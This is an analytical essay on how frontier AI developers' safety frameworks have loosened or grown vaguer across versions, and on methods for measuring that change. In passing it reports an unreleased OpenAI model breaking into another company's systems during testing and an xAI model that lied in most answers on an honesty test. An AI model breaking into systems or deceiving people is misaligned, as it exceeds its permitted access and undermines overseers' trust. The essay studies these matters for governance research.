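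Human readers can also audit a random sample. Suppose a policy contains 60 commitments and the author has removed the substance from six while keeping their scores high. An auditor who reads ten at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 20 raises the chance to 92%. The author must not know beforehand which passages the auditor will read. The auditor should also judge each passage without seeing its computer score, because a high score might make an empty promise look firm.

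## How frontier AI safety frameworks have changed between versions

The example clause can test a measure only on an invented edit. Developers' real revisions are a harder test because many tighten one commitment and loosen another, and some make a commitment clearer but weaker. A researcher has to know beforehand what changed and in which direction. Otherwise, a surprising score could mean either that the measure is bad or that the framework changed in an unexpected way.

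### The published versions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, as its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts. Four large developers have since published these versions:

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 1.0 (September 19, 2023), 2.0 (October 15, 2024), 2.1 (March 31, 2025), 2.2 (May 14, 2025), 3.0 (February 24, 2026), 3.1 (April 2, 2026), 3.2 (April 29, 2026), 3.3 (May 26, 2026), 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
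| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (December 18, 2023), 2 (April 15, 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 17, 2024), 2.0 (February 4, 2025), 3.0 (September 22, 2025), 3.1 (April 17, 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | First version (February 2025), replacement (April 8, 2026) |

That makes at least 13 revisions, eight of them Anthropic's. Anthropic made four within 134 days of publishing version 3.0, whereas OpenAI made one in almost three years. An average over revisions would therefore mostly reflect Anthropic's changes. Comparing the text each developer had in force on the same date each year is fairer.

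OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The company's stated reason was that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and the next model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include no new version.

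### Anthropic's promise to pause

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, describes Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a set of if-then rules. Under these rules, the company would pause if it did not put a required safeguard in place. Version 2 of the policy had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.0 drops that section, opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

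Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Gallagher reports blunter comments from two people at the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a capability could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

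GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than having a commitment the company won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable, but they concern whether the change was wise. The direction of the change is clear enough to test a measure against, because outsiders could once have pointed to a duty to pause and now can't.

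Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause development, in the words of its changelog, "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Anthropic's judgment is the only condition, as in Version 2 of the example clause. Anthropic says this was already true under version 3.0. A company can always choose to pause, so the statement adds no commitment, though it would raise a count of references to pausing.

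Anthropic later voluntarily postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks from November 2026, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. So a developer can act more cautiously than its framework requires. But if Anthropic had gone ahead in November, outsiders could not have called that a breach of a promise to pause.

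### Clearer, stricter or neither

The table shows the wording or rule before and after each change. It separates precision from strictness, as Abbott and colleagues do for treaties.

| Revision | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every three months, with the interval ambiguously defined | Tests every six months, with the interval clearly defined | More precise, less strict |
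| Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Less strict |
| Anthropic 3.0 | A duty to pause if safeguards aren't ready | No unilateral duty | Weaker obligation |
| Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold: "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same threshold, defined as doubling the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities | More precise |
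| Anthropic 3.2 | No stated power for its trust to order outside reviews | The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers | More delegation |
| OpenAI 2 | A critical level for persuasion | No such level | Narrower scope |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | A lower security standard against misuse | Security Level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups | Stricter and more specific |

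The change in the first row came after Anthropic finished one round of tests three days past its three-month limit, which it disclosed a year into the policy. In the new version, Anthropic clarified what the interval meant and doubled it, because it considered rushed tests worse. It listed four such shortfalls, judged that all posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The exact wording had exposed the company to criticism, since nobody could have noticed a three-day delay under a promise to test "regularly". The company then gave itself a looser limit, which it also worded exactly.

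Anthropic's version 2.2 shows how an exclusion can look like added detail. The revision added text about insiders, but it excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that Anthropic's security should be able to stop. Google DeepMind also added text about insiders in its version 3.1, but there the company promised more protection against them. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, the new standard starts from a security level defined by RAND, a research organization, and adds measures against insiders.

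Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a commitment becoming more specific. Readers had pointed out that the old threshold could mean a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote the first meaning into the policy, while describing the change as a clarification that left the substance much the same.

The clearer definition was precise about what to measure, but the result could still depend on whether it was applied to one model or to the whole company. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it said in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the finding was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2,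 was dated a day earlier and said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's research as a whole.

The second version of OpenAI's framework is difficult to classify as a whole, because a document can be better organized and still make weak promises. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus, clearer guidance and stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, agrees that the structure is more sensible and praises the new coverage of risks from models used inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance they must provide, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

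The same revision dropped persuasion. In the first version, a model reached the critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI said such risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm, but Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning weak in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind later added manipulation to its own framework. According to The Decoder, a third change let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. OpenAI's requirements can therefore depend on what another company does, much as Anthropic's did ten months later under its appendix on competitors.

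Google DeepMind and Meta explained their revisions mainly by describing additions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework its most comprehensive yet, covering more kinds of risk and refining how they are assessed. They said it resulted from work with outside experts. SaferAI's coders had found looser commitments in the same revision, without a clear reason for them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called its replacement framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said that protections had to keep pace with more capable models. Announcements emphasize improvements, so a researcher who coded only the stated reasons would find very little loosening.

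### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the broadest claim that pause promises have weakened. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and that some cite competitors' actions. Reviewers called this "moving goalpost". The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to June 3, so it includes the RSP up to version 3.3.

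The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff compiled public documents and benchmark results and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each area, with written reasons. They judged against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the final score is the average.

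The grades are a poor measure of vagueness. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, in the same edition that reported its retreat on pausing. The grade also covers how a company identifies and analyzes risks and who governs the process, so a company could abandon a central promise and keep the top grade.

The reviewers' level of agreement is also unknown because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. The panel's finding about pauses can still be checked, which matters more than its opinions. Anthropic's own explanation confirms the finding for that company. OpenAI's clause about rivals fits it, though the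 clause is an option to adjust safeguards and is less directly about pausing. A coder should match the clauses for Google DeepMind and Meta before counting either company as a known case of loosening.

The index also describes a newer kind of promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Version 1 of the example clause covers all three, despite its gaps.

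### Laws that hold developers to their own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write and implement a framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

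These rules could either preserve precise wording or encourage vague wording. Developers must justify changes, which makes it harder to loosen a clause quietly, and must publish their frameworks, which lets outsiders compare versions. But the laws leave most of the content to the developer, and a regulator could punish it for breaking any exact promise it makes, which gives it a reason to be vague. For example, a developer that takes two days to pause has broken a promise to pause within one, but it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise to take "appropriate measures". Companies have a similar reason to prefer broad warnings in their annual reports.

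The best evidence for the second effect is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, it is much thinner than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which Anthropic treats as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices match the Californian law and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, as the foundation.

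A more innocent explanation is that each law asks for particular contents, and a separate document may be the tidiest way to supply them. The companies may also have little fear of punishment, since the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, defends the law's open-endedness, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Whatever the companies' motive, a researcher now has to decide which of a company's two frameworks to score, and the legally binding one may be vaguer.

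### Detail in reports and roadmaps

Version 3.0 of the RSP created two kinds of companion document, which now contain much of the specific content. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out safety goals, and Risk Reports assess the danger from Anthropic's models. The version 2 RSP ran to about 17 pages, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 65 pages on a single threat, models acting on harmful goals of their own. The RSP's page count alone would therefore be a poor measure of how much Anthropic discloses.

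Roadmap goals can be very specific. One required Anthropic to develop an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, the method had to find weaknesses at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19. A program comparing the two versions of the roadmap would detect the loss of a deadline and a testable target, even though Anthropic removed the goal because it had met it. The archive also includes goals that Anthropic has substantially modified, so someone coding the changes has to read the stated status of each goal.

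OpenAI has also put exact rules outside its framework. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models at or above a stated level of capability. These rules are easier to check than most clauses in a safety framework. But OpenAI announced them in August 2026 without changing its framework, and it could drop them without revising it. On September 28, OpenAI published further guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

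### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher reports that, in the project's view, the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues harmful aims. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

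OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The two readings are:

1. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI must apply the safeguards.
2. If a model has High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, OpenAI must apply the safeguards.

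On the first reading, OpenAI broke its commitment if its measures fell short. On the second, it did so only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for. The extra condition narrows the duty, and until someone develops a reliable test, nobody can show that the duty applies and the decision stays with OpenAI.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Both often criticize the company, and the Midas Project is hardly neutral, since it started the dispute. Still, OpenAI's concession on page 29 suggests that the company expected ordinary readers to understand the framework in the first way. No independent body exists to settle the question.

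Google faced a similar argument in the same month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro model. Google first said that the evaluations of the earlier model applied, then that it had run additional ones. The word "material" left the company to judge whether the increase was large enough to require new evaluations.

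An exact number limits such arguments but doesn't end them. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The figure was clearly over the limit, so xAI didn't dispute it, but argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

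## Which measures would detect growing vagueness in AI safety frameworks

xAI has since dropped its 50% limit on lying. The version of its framework dated June 30, 2026 instead has general criteria for deciding whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*. A good measure of vagueness would register the loss of that number, but would not react when a developer only rewrites a paragraph. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers, so there are now known changes to try the measures on.

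### Four questions for each measure

A measure of vagueness in these documents has to distinguish weakening from strengthening and work with a few versions from about a dozen developers. It also has to remain reliable when documents get longer or move detail into companion documents, and when authors write to score well on it. The table shows how each measure meets or fails these requirements, along with its scores for the example clause.

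| Measure | Version 1 → Version 2 | Tells weakening from strengthening? | Works with few documents? | Copes with growth and moved detail? | Resists gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to previous version (cosine) | 0.67 between the two | No | Yes, without rarity weights | No | No |
| Boilerplate | 72% → 0% or 0% → 81%, depending on the common phrase | No | No | No | No |
| Named entities | 3.4% → 0% | Only if a name, number or date disappears | Yes | Only as a plain count that includes companion documents | No |
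| Weak modals | 0% → 7.7% | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Modal verbs after "we" | 2 duties → 2 options | Often | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fog index | 9.9 → 12.9 | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bloat | 31% → 69%, with assumed summaries | Unproven | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Language model comparing both versions | Not scored | Probably | Yes | If it also receives the companion documents | Partly |
| Hand-coded obligation and precision of the pause | 6 and 4 → 3 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if coders read the companion documents | Better than the rest |

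Any score averaged over a whole document can hide growing vagueness when the document gets longer. By Zhu's count, Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments to a framework that had 49, so more than half the commitments in the new version have no earlier counterpart. Meta could have loosened every old commitment and still improved its average if the new ones were specific enough.

Detail moved to other documents has mattered less so far. Of the 230 commitments that Zhu counted as weakened, removed or relocated, only eight had moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations. That number could grow, because Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain a separate document for legal compliance.

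### Predicted scores for three real revisions

Zhu quotes the old and new wording of a number of commitments, which makes it possible to calculate what the measures would report. Three of them changed in different ways:

- Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, became vaguer. The old text spoke of progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the new text says "from historical rates".
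- Anthropic's promise to pause, between versions 1.0 and 2.0, became vaguer and looser. A duty to pause scaling or delay deployment became a duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".
- Microsoft's promise to discuss improvements to its framework became looser but stayed equally exact. The interval went from six months to at least every twelve.

The table follows the counting rules used for the example clause. It leaves out the label of Google DeepMind's threshold and uses only the first sentence of Anthropic's new passage. The precision codes in the last row are one reader's judgment on the seven-step scale.

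| Measure | Google DeepMind: vaguer | Anthropic: vaguer and looser | Microsoft: looser, equally exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Text with an eight-word phrase from the old version | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Named entities | 5.0% → 0% | 2.5% → 0% | 5.6% → 5.0% |
| Weak modals | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 5.6% → 5.0% |
| Strong modals | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2.5% | 5.6% → 5.0% |
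| Fog index | 18.0 → 21.4 | 24.0 → 23.0 | 11.6 → 12.0 |
| Coded precision | 4 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 5 → 5 |

The strong-modal measure gives the wrong result for Anthropic. The old promise used "we commit to", which is not on the word list, and the new one uses "will", which is, so a program would rate the weaker promise as firmer. The Fog index also moves slightly in the wrong direction for Anthropic. The weak-modal measure detects neither of the clauses that became vaguer, and the share of weak modals falls for Microsoft only because the sentence is two words longer.

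The number of named entities falls, as it should, in both clauses that became vaguer. For Anthropic this is a coincidence, because the only entity in the old sentence is the company's own name. For Google DeepMind the measure works as intended, since the count falls because the baseline years were removed.

The measures would do better on some other changes. The same Google DeepMind revision changed a statement that the company "will" update safety cases to one that it "may" update them "if deemed necessary", and replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". A hedge count would detect only the first edit, and an entity count only the second. Zhu found that most material changes in the frameworks concerned scope, the people involved or the consequences of a result, not the strength of the verb.

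Microsoft's precision score correctly stays the same when the interval changes from six months to twelve, because outsiders can check either one equally easily. Measuring only vagueness would miss that the company halved the frequency, so strictness needs a separate code.

Privacy policies also show that a count of vague words can fall while readers find some wording getting vaguer. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of AI companies' policies. The share of sentences with at least one obfuscating word, such as "might" or "sometimes", fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. But when the researchers read the edits, they found that some companies had replaced explicit references to laws with broader phrases. Mistral weakened a claim to use "best practices" to "good practices", a change that a list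 of hedges would probably miss. Several companies entered the sample late, so the decline might also reflect which companies published policies in each year.

### Existing attempts to score versions by computer

Zhu's study comes closest to a computer-scored history of safety frameworks. A Claude model made the first pass, following a written codebook and copying out the old and new text of each commitment. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one change.

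Three repeat runs of the same model agreed closely (an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91) on whether each commitment had been kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Two other Claude models reached 0.92 agreement with the final codes on a sample of 50 commitments. But agreement was only 0.78 in a blind recoding of the 249 rows where a rerun had disagreed with the codes. No person other than Zhu coded anything, and Zhu both wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. The high agreement shows that Claude models apply the codebook consistently, but not that human readers would agree with them.

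Two of the 12 version pairs are from Anthropic, which makes Claude. There is no sign that the models favored Anthropic. In those two pairs, 103 of the 117 changes to existing commitments (88%) count as weakenings, removals or relocations, compared with 75% across all developers.

Other work covers only part of the task. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had language models compare AI safety policy documents with one another. The models' scores differed from human readers' scores by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale, although the readers agreed closely among themselves. An error that large could hide most real revisions. The paper recommends using the models to draft comparisons for people to review.

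*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) codes what one version of a framework requests, demands or encourages. It finds, for example, that the framework requests but does not demand accountability from a board committee if the chief executive bypasses risk evaluations. Coders could apply the same distinction to successive versions.

Commercial trackers also compare texts automatically. ConductAtlas (2026) reported a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in July 2026 and correctly rated it as minor, because only a list of links to other articles had changed. The text it compared had eight sentences, so the tracker was probably following the web page that introduces the framework rather than the framework itself.

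### A protocol for tracking commitments

The following procedure combines the best features of these attempts with the rules for hand-coding.

1. Fix the corpus. Save every version of every framework, with its date and a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Version numbers are not enough. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. In one of them, Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Save companion documents too, because developers can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with three earlier texts of its compliance framework. Include posts that state a standing rule, such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes training frontier models without live internet access. Leave out reports on single models, which describe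 what a developer did, not what it promises.

2. Split the text into single commitments, each with one actor and one action. Count statements such as "We test every model" as firm promises, as Zhu does, because in a policy the present tense describes a standing practice. Leave out descriptions of risks.

3. Match the commitments across versions in both directions, by subject and not by wording, and let one old commitment have several successors. A program can draft the matches. Tao and colleagues paired each old sentence with the most similar new one and recorded a deletion if the similarity was not above 0.5. This works for light edits, but Meta's rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The two rules have no words in common, so a program would probably record a deletion and an unrelated addition.

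4. Code seven elements of each commitment: the trigger, threshold, action, responsible person, deadline, outside check and amount of discretion. For each element, record separately whether it became clearer or vaguer and whether it became stricter or looser. Zhu counts a commitment that moved both ways as weakened, and 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments were of this kind. Recording the two directions separately avoids having to choose.

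5. Have two people code every pair independently and blind, with the two texts labeled A and B in random order.

6. Add language models from several companies as extra raters, check them against the human codes, and use them mainly to find commitments that the coders overlooked.

7. Report levels and changes. The level is the number of commitments in each version that an outsider could check. The changes are the numbers that became clearer, vaguer, stricter or looser, plus deletions and additions. Give alpha for each element and the range of results that the disputed codes allow. Report everything twice, for the framework alone and with its companion documents, so that readers can see whether missing detail has moved or vanished.

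The conclusion can depend on how the last step treats new commitments. Zhu found that 75% of changes weakened or removed a commitment, but that figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting each of them as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%. That would be too generous, since a new promise to "consider" something adds little. The coders should therefore rate the strength of each new commitment instead of counting all of them or none.

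### One promise, step by step

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good test of the protocol because the revision made parts of it clearer. The corpus is version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, and version 2.0, from October 2024. The sentence in version 1.0 contains two actions, to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment. A strict coder would split it in two, but the table keeps the actions together for brevity.

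| Element | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Scaling outruns the company's ability to follow its safety procedures | "We determine" that a model requires safeguards the company can't implement immediately | Looser |
| Threshold | The safety level that corresponds to the model | ASL-3, a named safety level | Clearer, but narrower |
| Action | Pause scaling, delay deployment or both | Reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" | Vaguer and looser |
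| Responsible person | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures | Clearer |
| Deadline | None | "Promptly" | Barely clearer |
| Outside check | None | None | None |
| Discretion | Which of the two actions to take | Also what risk is acceptable and which substitute measures are good enough | More |

A program that counted named officers and safety levels would rate the new version as more specific, which is true of those elements. But if the company had kept scaling without the safeguards, an outsider could have accused it of breaking the old promise. Under the new promise, the company could answer that it had acted promptly and that the remaining risk was acceptable. The code for the action matters most here, which is another reason not to add the elements into a total.

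Matching this clause to its successor is the most difficult step. Zhu matched the old promise to the passage on interim measures and recorded a weakening that Anthropic's changelog did not mention. However, by version 2.2 at the latest, the policy also said that Anthropic would pause training if a model in pre-training became as capable as one that required stronger security. If that passage also counts as a successor, the promise to pause became narrower but partly survived until version 3.0. Two careful coders could disagree about this, so the report should give both results.

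### Separating the law from competition and learning

If the protocol shows that frameworks have become vaguer since 2025, the timing alone won't be enough to identify the cause. Legal duties might be responsible, but over the same period competition grew and developers learned more about their models.

The obvious first step is to compare revisions from before and after California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Zhu found that 78% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings, removals or relocations before that date, and 72% after it. Changes also didn't become easier to find once the law required developers to justify them. In their own accounts of their revisions, developers failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before the law and 67% after it. The 60% and 67% figures come from three revisions before the date and five after it, so the difference could easily be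 due to chance.

Developers can also respond to a law before it takes effect. xAI published a renamed framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, so Zhu's comparison includes it in the "before" group. Moving it to the other group makes the shares 80% and 71%. The move has little effect because the revision changed only four existing commitments, but a larger revision on the same day could have reversed a finding.

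A stronger design would compare developers that the law covers with others that it doesn't, as Lang and Stice-Lawrence did for accounting standards, but there are too few suitable developers. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA each have only one labeled version in Zhu's corpus, so they have no revisions to compare. Of the seven that have revised their frameworks, the South Korean company Naver is the most likely to fall outside the American and European rules, but South Korea has its own AI law. Even if Naver were a perfect comparison, the most extreme possible result would occur by chance one time in seven, because any of the seven developers would be equally likely to produce it.

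Comparing documents within a single company is more promising. A researcher can compare how Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary and legal documents state the same commitment on the same date. The company's competitors and knowledge are the same for both texts. If the legal document is consistently vaguer, legal exposure is a likely reason, but the difference could also arise because the company chose what to put in each document and wrote them for different readers.

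Researchers can also compare topics within a document. If legal exposure causes vagueness, commitments that a law requires developers to keep should loosen more than voluntary ones. Some wording will match the law for reasons unrelated to vagueness. METR (2025) published a free template framework based mainly on the EU's code, and a later version includes text derived from the Californian law. Developers that copied it would have more similar frameworks without promising less.

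A company's stated reasons for a change are generally weaker evidence, but they can identify single cases. Microsoft says in its changelog that it adjusted how often it updates its framework "to align with regulatory obligations". Its interval for discussing improvements went from six months to twelve, and the EU's code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. A legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. The new promise is just as exact, so this is evidence that the law loosened a commitment, not that it made one vaguer.

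Competition should mostly affect commitments that slow a company down relative to its rivals, especially promises to pause. In 2024, before Anthropic dropped its promise, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht (quoted by Gallagher) predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns.

The timing also makes competition a better explanation than legal duties for the clauses about competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, and that September Google DeepMind allowed comparisons with competitors to inform deployment decisions. Both changes came before the Californian law took effect, and OpenAI's came before the EU had published its code. Competition explains less about the loss of exact wording elsewhere. For example, xAI deleted a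 limit on lying that had already embarrassed the company, and the replacement text uses the EU code's term "systemic risk".

Changes that reflect learning should go in both directions, come soon after an incident or a difficult round of tests, and mainly affect the commitments that event concerns. OpenAI says that it strengthened its safeguards for training, testing and deployment after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A researcher can record the date of each event and check whether related commitments changed more than the rest of the document. Zhu's codes don't allow this check, because they record what changed but not what preceded it.

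If researchers publish their codebook and predictions before New York's law takes effect and OpenAI's rewritten framework appears, they can't adjust them to fit the results. New York's law is a weak test of legal effects, though, because it will mostly add duties for companies that California's law already covers. OpenAI's revision might be more informative if the company changes its legal document at a different time, since researchers could then follow the same commitments in both the framework and the legal document.
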